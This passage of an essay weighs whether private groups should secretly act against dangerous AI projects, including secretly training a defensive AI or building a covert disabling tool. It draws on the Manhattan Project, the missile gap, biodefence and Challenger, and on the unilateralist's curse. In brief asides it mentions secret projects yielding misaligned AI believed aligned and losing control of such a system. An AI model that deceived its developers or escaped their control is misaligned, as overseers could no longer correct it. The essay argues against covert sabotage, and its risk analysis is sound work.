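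The same calculation applies to a private group. Suppose a countermeasure lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if the dangerous project is real, and by nothing if it isn't. The countermeasure itself adds 1 point of risk and provoking others adds 2, whether or not the project is real. The countermeasure then lowers total risk only if the group is more than 60% sure the project is real. If the group was 80% sure and new evidence reduces that to 40%, it should stop.

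AI differs from these cases in an important way, because companies say publicly that they are trying to build AGI. Outsiders still have to guess how close a company is, how dangerous its system would be and whether it would slow down if others did, and a group could be badly wrong about these things.

### Why only Rotblat left

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day in the fight against Germany. When it became clear towards the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain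 on Christmas Eve.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. They most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

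Security officers made it harder for Rotblat's example to spread. They had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He easily refuted it, but the head of intelligence still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Belfield quotes a passage from the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg saying that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he talked, but Rotblat's extract doesn't mention this.

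A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the information that persuaded Rotblat to leave was available to everyone at Los Alamos. So secrecy doesn't explain why the others stayed, though it did keep them from hearing a respected colleague argue that the reason for the project had gone. Popp and colleagues write that the project's momentum was immense by then. In 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms before using the bomb. James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman. Shortly before becoming secretary of state, Byrnes had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

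Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study that instead concludes from these failures that the only reliable way to influence such decisions is to be the person who makes them. Langosco is not fully convinced. The lesson seems to favour a private group that keeps control of its countermeasure, but most of the group's engineers would be no better placed than Szilard was to influence its decisions. They would need a leader who set out in advance what evidence would lead the group to end the project, and the freedom to tell each other when they thought that evidence had appeared.

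### What wartime secrecy kept out

About 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, and the public still didn't know what it was for. This weakens the claim that a huge project can never stay hidden, although a wartime government could use censorship and build remote towns for its workers. As Kokotajlo notes, the project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most after the war.

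Ord describes how thorough the Soviet spying was. By September 1941 Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that showed a bomb was practical. American scientists got the report at about the same time or slightly later, because the official in charge of their programme had filed it away without showing them. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

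Even attempts to keep the bomb project secret revealed information about it. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when famous physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government released a public history of the project that accidentally mentioned a serious reactor problem, then removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

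Many of the spies wanted no money and thought they were helping the world. Ord suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks from AI projects in the same way. If ideas leak within two months to two years, as they did from the wartime projects, developers cannot count on having time for safety research after building a powerful system. In case B, the group would therefore have to assume that a rival might soon have its methods without its safety precautions.

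Secrecy worked better against the people who might have questioned the project. Roosevelt confined nuclear policy to a small political committee, and the scientists were ordered not to discuss it. Ord thinks this was a big mistake because the scientists had thought much more about an arms race than the politicians had. Katzke and Futerman expect a secret race to superintelligence to exclude the public in the same way.

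### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. It might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough heat to sustain the reaction until the whole atmosphere, and perhaps the sea, had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk.

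The team did more calculations and found that Teller's assumptions had greatly exaggerated the danger. A runaway reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it. This convinced Teller and the others, and when the army tested the first bomb in July 1945, no runaway reaction occurred. But Ord points out that nobody outside the secret project could check the calculations, and that the people who did them very much wanted the bomb to work. He also questions whether a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the checks were good enough.

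Nuclear scientists of similar ability got a different calculation badly wrong in 1954. Before the Castle Bravo test, they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

So a tiny estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is wrong, and if it is wrong the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The total is about

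0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the group should spend its effort on finding mistakes, and outside reviewers are good at that. These numbers are only illustrative.

The developers in case B would be in a worse position than the wartime physicists, who could calculate from well-tested laws how fast hot air loses energy. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting whether a powerful AI will do what its developers intended. The physicists deserve credit for stopping to investigate a worry that many teams would have dismissed. According to Belfield, the Germans had the same worry, and it was one of the reasons they didn't pursue a bomb.

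### Four missiles

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel of experts warned the American government of a missile gap. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

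Daniel Ellsberg worked on this problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. He and another young analyst didn't join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. But a secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four of the missiles, while the United States had about 40. The Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to, so Ellsberg had been wrong about their aims as well as how many missiles they had.

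Secrecy on both sides helped the error persist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and outsiders could not easily check. In Washington, officials sidelined doubts from the Army and the Navy and classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret. Ellsberg later blamed his security clearances, because access to secret estimates had made him and his colleagues more confident in a false picture.

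Belfield guesses that the scare brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. The build-up continued even after the United States learned the truth. In October 1961 an American official humiliated Khrushchev with a speech making clear that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield treats the Soviet nuclear test nine days later, the largest in history, as a response, but Khrushchev had announced it before the speech.

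These examples don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. One commenter noted that Belfield chose two cases that support the warning, and that American experts also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that the cases are cautionary tales and that somebody should study how common each error is.

For AI, the missile gap may be the better comparison, because the Soviet missile programme was real and the dispute was about its size and purpose. Satellites could eventually photograph missile sites. They can also photograph data centres, but they can't show what an unreleased model can do, so a mistaken estimate of a rival's AI could last longer. A private group usually has even less access to secret information than RAND did. This would protect it from the false confidence that Ellsberg describes, but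 it might have no way to discover that it was wrong.

### Biodefence that looked like attack

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat.

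American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American agents had deliberately fed Moscow the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he had believed the American programme existed until he toured old American weapons sites in 1991. But the Soviet programme also had powerful supporters with jobs and budgets to protect, so it might have continued even if Moscow had known the truth.

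Biological research is especially open to this kind of suspicion, because testing a vaccine against a weapon requires something close to the weapon. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly been doing such work. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could build one unnoticed, and had made a harmless substitute for anthrax there. It also planned to recreate a genetically modified anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to test the American vaccine against it.

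The government considered all this lawful because its purpose was defensive. The convention allows countries to keep germs for protective purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. But a separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and has no explicit exception for defence. Critics thought the copied bomb broke this rule, though defenders could answer that the CIA had no hostile purpose. Both readings are plausible because the rule depends on intentions that nobody else can see. If American spies had found a foreign government secretly testing a germ bomb, officials in Washington would hardly have accepted the same explanation.

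The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention use to reassure each other. In July 2001 it had rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect secret defence work. The revelations gave any government that wanted a germ weapons programme an excuse, though nobody can say how much they influenced other countries.

This historical case most resembles case B, in which a rival would also struggle to tell defence from attack. The American agencies at least worked for an elected government and their lawyers reviewed their plans, whereas a private group could offer only its word that it was acting in self-defence.

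### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of those revelations, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to a strain that American defence researchers had used for years, though many officials had first suspected foreign terrorists.

In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case of the 2001 anthrax letters, concluding that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care and suggested that he had wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine programme. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

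The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It didn't judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory, but several of his colleagues never believed he did it.

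If the FBI was right, a defensive programme gave one of its own staff the material, the skill and perhaps the motive for the attack it was supposed to guard against. The case against Ivins is too uncertain to prove this, but the risk exists whether or not he was guilty. Anyone with access to a dangerous tool might misuse it, and the government greatly expanded biodefence research after the letters, which gave many more people access. The developers of a covert disabling tool would face the same problem, and they couldn't safely ask the police to investigate a theft.

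### Why Loomis's laboratory went well

Alfred Loomis was a Wall Street banker who spent much of his fortune on physics. In the 1920s he set up a private laboratory in a mansion at Tuxedo Park, near New York, where he worked with some of the world's best scientists. By 1940 he expected the United States to enter the war, and his team was building a radar that used microwaves. These short radio waves can locate a target more precisely than long ones and need a smaller aerial, so a set could fit inside an aircraft. But the Americans had no microwave source that was powerful enough.

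The British had one, the cavity magnetron, and shared it with the United States in September 1940. Loomis by then headed the microwave committee of a new government body for defence research. Within weeks he helped set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he closed his own and moved its equipment there. The new laboratory eventually employed almost 4,000 people and designed about half of the radar the Allies used in the war. Loomis also proposed a long-range radio navigation system that ships used for decades.

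Loomis's money and freedom mattered most at the beginning, when he could hire people and try things without waiting for an official to approve a budget. He brought the work under public authority as soon as a public body could take it over. This was easier for him than for most people, because the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was his cousin and trusted him. Loomis used that access to get the government involved, whereas a group in case C would have to keep its work secret from the government.

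The secrecy around radar was also limited. The Allies kept the designs from an enemy in a declared war, but hundreds of scientists in two countries could examine and improve them. When the Germans recovered a magnetron from a crashed British bomber in early 1943, the Allies lost the secret but kept much of their lead, because they had the factories and the trained people. Radar was not purely defensive, since bombers used it to find cities at night, but governments made the decision to use it that way.

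Loomis is also an easy example to choose because he succeeded. Other rich amateurs with private laboratories presumably wasted their money, and few people have heard of them. Their failures did little harm, and if Loomis had been wrong about microwaves, he would only have lost part of his fortune, and the armed forces would have gone on using the radar they had.

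## Why do well-meaning actors act alone too often?

When Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its neutron measurements in April 1939, the other laboratories' silence became pointless. Any laboratory could have released the information, so the team that worried least about the consequences decided for all of them. Joliot's team had its own reasons to publish first, but the same thing can happen when nobody has anything to gain.

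Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, even if the others object. Even if they all want what is best for everybody, each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. If they all act on their own estimates, a harmful step will go ahead if even one of them mistakenly expects it to do more good than harm.

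One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The formula

Let *F* be the chance that one actor correctly judges a harmful step to be harmful. If *N* actors judge it independently, the chance that they all get it right is *F* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and acts is therefore

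1 − *F*ᴺ

To find *F*, Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time, so *F* is about 0.841. At least one of five actors will go ahead 58% of the time, and at least one of ten 82% of the time.

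| True value of the step | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

Slightly harmful steps almost always go ahead once enough people can take them, while very harmful ones usually don't. The values in the table are multiples of a typical error, so if everyone's errors doubled, a step in the −1 row would move to the −0.5 row. The curse is therefore worst when nobody knows much about the consequences, and a group planning to block an AI system that doesn't exist yet knows very little about them.

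This calculation assumes that nobody is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth. In practice, people also tend to favour their own plans, which makes the problem worse.

Differences in boldness can have the same effect as differences in judgement. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives the example of an organisation deciding whether to take a risky bet. If all its members had to agree, the organisation would take the bet only if the chance of winning was at least 73%. If any one member could approve it, 11% would be enough.

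The formula exaggerates the problem if the actors make the same mistakes. Groups that worry about AI often read the same forecasts and talk to the same people. If their errors were identical, ten groups would behave like one, and the 82% would fall to 16%. But their agreement would then provide no more evidence than one group's judgment.

The argument for private action assumes that, among many developers of dangerous AI, one will eventually be careless. A group that accepts this reasoning should also accept that, among the many groups that might try to stop those developers, one will act rashly, and that it might be the one that does.

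The curse also works in reverse. If every country has to accept a treaty, one country that underestimates the benefits can block it for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, although some vetoes simply reflect national interests. A defender of private action could fairly cite this as one reason governments fail to agree on slowing AI.

### Lifting the curse

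The paper proposes a principle of conformity. People who want to help everybody, and who know that others could take the same step, should become less willing to take it alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

They can start by sharing their evidence and talking to each other. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult step correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is only about 35%. If checks by colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. But well-informed people can still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

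An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so it should ask how good the step is likely to be if everybody else has decided against it. It should therefore act only when its estimate is well above zero. If the true values of possible steps are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. When four actors use that threshold, a step with a true value of −1 goes ahead 9% of the time, compared with about half the time if they use a threshold of zero. A step with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

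Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five people may act, the step with a true value of −1 goes ahead 16% of the time instead of 58%. If the five take a majority vote, it goes ahead only 3% of the time, because at least three of them have to make the same mistake.

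Existing laws can serve this purpose, and people can also create new procedures. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote on whether to act can mislead if only those able to act take part, because it leaves out people who could have acquired the means but thought it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among private groups that already own disabling tools would exclude nearly everyone who had decided against building one.

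### What secrecy hides

Most of these remedies, such as discussion among experts or a ruling by an institution, work only if other people know about the project. A secret group can still raise its own threshold or imagine how a vote would go, which the paper suggests for people who can't communicate. But the right threshold depends on how many others could act, and the imagined vote depends on what they think. If four groups could act but one wrongly believes it is alone, it will set its threshold at 0 when it should be 1.

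Refusals are especially hard to see, because people who decide against a dangerous step rarely announce it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. When Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might cause an enormous explosion, he at first told nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think other physicists may well have done the same. Somebody who had the idea later would not have known that others had already kept quiet about it.

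Hearing about these refusals could reverse a decision. Suppose a step is as likely to be good as bad, and each group judges such steps correctly 75% of the time. A group that favours the step should be 75% confident that it is good. If the group learns that an equally reliable group has independently rejected the step, its confidence should fall to 50%. A second such rejection should lower it to 25%. If all three groups keep their deliberations secret, the first stays at 75% and goes ahead.

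Secrecy can also hide that others are already acting. In the example with ten actors and a true value of −1, an average of 1.6 go ahead. The formula covers only whether anyone acts. That is enough for publishing a secret, because a second publication adds little. But a second covert attack can provoke a rival again, and a second secretly trained defensive AI adds another chance of losing control of one.

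Mistakes can last longer when outsiders can't check the work. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make a weapon, but this meant few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

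A group could ask a few trusted people for advice in confidence. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that incentives in science already discourage researchers from seeking early advice, and a group that fears leaks has another reason not to ask. The advice is useful only if the group is willing to accept a no. If it keeps asking until someone says yes, it recreates the curse among its own advisers. With ten independent advisers, there is an 82% chance that at least one would approve the step with a true value of −1.

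### How people behave in experiments

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people allow for the unilateralist's curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in some experiments, while members of the public played economic games in others. The people who could make an event happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

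In one real case, a team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping somebody make a weapon. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1% chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would make it.

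In the experiments, people often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes held back even when going ahead looked like the better choice. The tendency to go ahead was usually stronger, so people acted too often.

One of the games shows how large the error can be. In 2025, Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilt it as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player chooses B. Each player gets a private hint about where the prize is and knows how reliable it is, with reliability ranging from 51% to 100%.

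In the simulation's approximation of the original data, players in groups of three chose B once a hint in its favour was about 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of 75%. Players in larger groups should have been much more cautious. The best threshold was about 90% for ten players and 96% for forty, but players in groups of forty still chose B at about 77%. If all forty applied the 77% threshold exactly, the group would open B in about 90% of the rounds in which the prize was in A, compared with about 5% at the best threshold.

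Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar made players slightly more cautious, by about four percentage points. Joshua Lewis and colleagues also found that people overused their power less when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is somewhat reassuring about case C, the covert disabling tool, because few private groups can build one today and its makers would know the stakes were enormous. But AI could soon make such tools much easier to build. And if people dislike sole responsibility mainly because they fear blame, secrecy would weaken this restraint, since nobody would know whom to blame.

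### Would rational actors avoid it?

One objection to the curse, made in a forum post using mathematics from research on juries, is that fully rational actors would not simply follow their own judgement. An actor who thinks a step is good knows that its choice matters only if nobody else acts. If everybody else is following their own judgement, their inaction means that they all think the step is bad, so the actor should hold back. But if everybody always holds back for this reason, their inaction is no evidence about the step, and the actor should trust its own judgement. Rational actors can settle on a compromise in which those who favour the step take it only some of the time.

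Suppose there are fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time, the step is as likely to be good as harmful, and wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly holding back. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful step goes ahead 99% of the time. Under the compromise, each actor who favours the step takes it with a probability of about 15%. A harmful step then goes ahead 43% of the time and a good one 82% of the time. A majority vote would make the wrong decision less than 2% of the time, whether the step is harmful or good. Rationality therefore makes the curse much weaker, but perfectly rational actors who can't talk to one another still do far worse than ordinary actors who vote.

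This solution requires no communication, so it could in principle work between secret projects. But each group would need to know roughly how many others there were and how reliable they were, and to trust them to reason in the same way.

People also find this reasoning hard. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, ran a voting experiment in which the best vote depended on what others must have known if the participant's vote decided the result. Depending on how much feedback they received, 50–80% of participants chose badly, and neither experience nor hints solved the problem. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, however, found that many participants behaved as if they understood this reasoning in several versions of a jury game, though they largely failed in another.

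Esponda and Vespa traced the mistakes mainly to events that participants had to imagine; people learned much better from events that had happened. An engineer who hears that three respected groups considered a disabling tool and rejected it will probably take notice. An engineer working in secret has to imagine those refusals and work out what they would mean, which most of the participants could not do.

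### Rebels who were right

A better objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if people had always followed a principle of conformity, because rebels and visionaries began much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing.

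"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. Scholars in the past may also have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have pushed them towards a better balance. The 2013 version adds that humanity's many gambles on science were really one large bet, which paid off, perhaps by luck, and may still have been unwise.

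*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong, because people who defy their group can lose funding, friends or their freedom. It cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people who did great good by acting alone. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the curse. If so, adding a principle of conformity would make them too timid. The participants in the experiments presumably had this instinct and still acted too often, but unlike some people who defy their group, they did not risk prison.

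These examples offer little support for a secret countermeasure. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could try and then stop. Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, helped prevent an irreversible step. Schindler and Tubman worked in secret, but the authorities they deceived had different aims, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Ellsberg gave the public information that officials had hidden, so more people could judge the war, while a secret project keeps people from judging the project itself.

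The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology requires particular caution, but says that people in that field understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. A private group building a disabling tool to save the world would be an example of such well-meaning people acting alone. In the comments, one reader argued that the curse matters more over time because new technology increasingly lets people do things with global and irreversible effects. Another replied that people in every age could have claimed their times were special.

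### Where institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often keeps the curse under control without anyone reasoning perfectly. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Markets benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs, since most of their failures hurt few other people and some of their successes help everyone.

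This fits case A, the group that finds and repairs software flaws. The software's maintainers check each repair and can reject it or undo it later. An overoptimistic group will mostly waste the maintainers' time, although it could do serious damage if it mishandled its list of flaws.

Armstrong thinks people should take the curse seriously for three kinds of risk: unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would be all three. Governments have begun to act since then, but a group that hides its project from them gives up the protection Armstrong relies on. If it is wrong about a defensive AI or a disabling tool, no later stage of testing will catch the mistake.

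### When others hold back for bad reasons

A secret group could still argue that other people's restraint is only weak evidence against acting. The curse depends on everyone who holds back having honestly judged the step to be harmful, but engineers might refuse to sabotage a dangerous project because they own shares in it or because sabotage is a crime. If they would have refused whether or not the step was good, their refusals are no evidence against it, and the group that was 75% confident should stay at 75%.

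This objection is still valid when the step is irreversible and hidden, but secrecy makes it hard to use. The group would have to find out why others held back, but it can't ask them about its actual plan, and it will be tempted to assume that they were cowards. It can ask the general question in public without revealing its project, and several people have already answered. Critch and Kokotajlo, who both fear an AI catastrophe, have published their objections to forcible shutdowns by AI developers and to secret AGI projects, and neither gives fear of prison as a reason.

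A group usually does better to wait before taking a step that can't be undone, because another group can still act later. But the catastrophe the group fears can't be undone either, so waiting is dangerous if this is the last chance to prevent it. A group that can't see what others are planning may easily believe it has the last chance, and several groups could believe this at the same time.

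## How do developers come to overrate their own safety?

A group that believes it has the last chance to prevent a catastrophe has a strong motive to conclude that its own system is safe. If the conclusion is wrong, the cause may be honest error, overconfidence or self-deception. New evidence usually corrects an honest error, but it may do little to correct the other two.

An honest error comes from missing or misread evidence. Anthropic may have made one with the filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and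 that it changed a past risk rating for the worse after discovering it.

Overconfident people trust their judgement more than its record warrants. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about people's reports of how well their own work is going.

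People deceive themselves when they hold a belief because it suits their aims or self-image, and discount evidence they would accept in someone else's case. This double standard is a sign of self-deception. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee asked doctors in training about gifts and visits from drug companies. Of these doctors, 61% said the gifts and visits did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors.

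Real organisations mix all three. Kokotajlo predicts that a secret AGI project would produce a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned, and any of the three could lead to that result.

### Two estimates for the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

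Estimates for the main engines alone differed in a similar way. Engineers at the NASA centre responsible for the engines put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if management's was.

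Management was confident partly because it confused how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was. When an expert pointed out that about one in 25 earlier rockets had failed, officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA officials also treated near misses as reassurance. Before a leaking seal in a booster rocket destroyed Challenger, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on earlier flights, in one case eroding a seal a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. But the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant there was a problem that nobody understood.

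Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to impress the government to keep its funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. He didn't decide between them. An outsider often can't tell whether a group is misleading others or has misled itself, and a group that misleads others for long enough may come to believe its own claims.

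### Five ways to lose judgement

Motivated reasoning is the habit of examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit in which a man injured in a road accident wanted $100,000. One student in each pair represented him and the other represented the defendant. Both predicted what a judge would award and were paid for accuracy. Their predictions differed by about $7,000 on average when they learned their roles after reading the papers, and by about $18,600 when they learned them before.

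All the students had the same papers and a financial reason to be accurate, so neither ignorance nor lying explains the difference. They differed because each read the case as a lawyer for one side. The developers of a defensive AI are in a similar position, because they know from the start which answer about its safety would let them continue.

Who joins and who stays can also lead to error. A secret project can't advertise, so its founders will mostly recruit people they know who already accept the plan. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) held small-group discussions in a liberal Colorado city and a conservative one about political questions such as climate change. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and the members of each group disagreed less with each other.

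Departures have a similar effect. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Suppose five of a project's ten engineers think it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other five think 8%, so that the average is 5%. If three of the more worried engineers resign, the staff's average estimate falls to 3.7%, even though nobody has changed their mind or improved the system.

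Sunk costs make a project hard to abandon. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people whether they would spend $1 million on a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor was already selling a better one. When told the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 85% said yes, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing. The decisions were imaginary, but most of Rotblat's colleagues also stayed at Los Alamos after Germany had given up its bomb project. The members of a secret group may have risked prison as well as money, and they will have nothing to show for it if they stop.

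Well-meaning developers may also assume that a system built for a good purpose will do good. Between 1939 and 1945, counsellors in Massachusetts visited hundreds of boys at home to keep them out of trouble, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The organisers had paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which one in each pair to help. McCord traced both groups three decades later for *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). About two thirds of the treated men who answered her questions said the programme had helped them. But the treated group had done no better than the untreated group at staying out of court, and had done worse on several measures, including alcoholism, repeat offending and early death.

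McCord compared many outcomes, so chance may explain some of the differences. Without the coin toss, though, nobody would have had reason to doubt the grateful men. The developers in case B, who secretly train a defensive AI, will know that they mean well, but their good intentions won't restrain the system if they misjudge its alignment.

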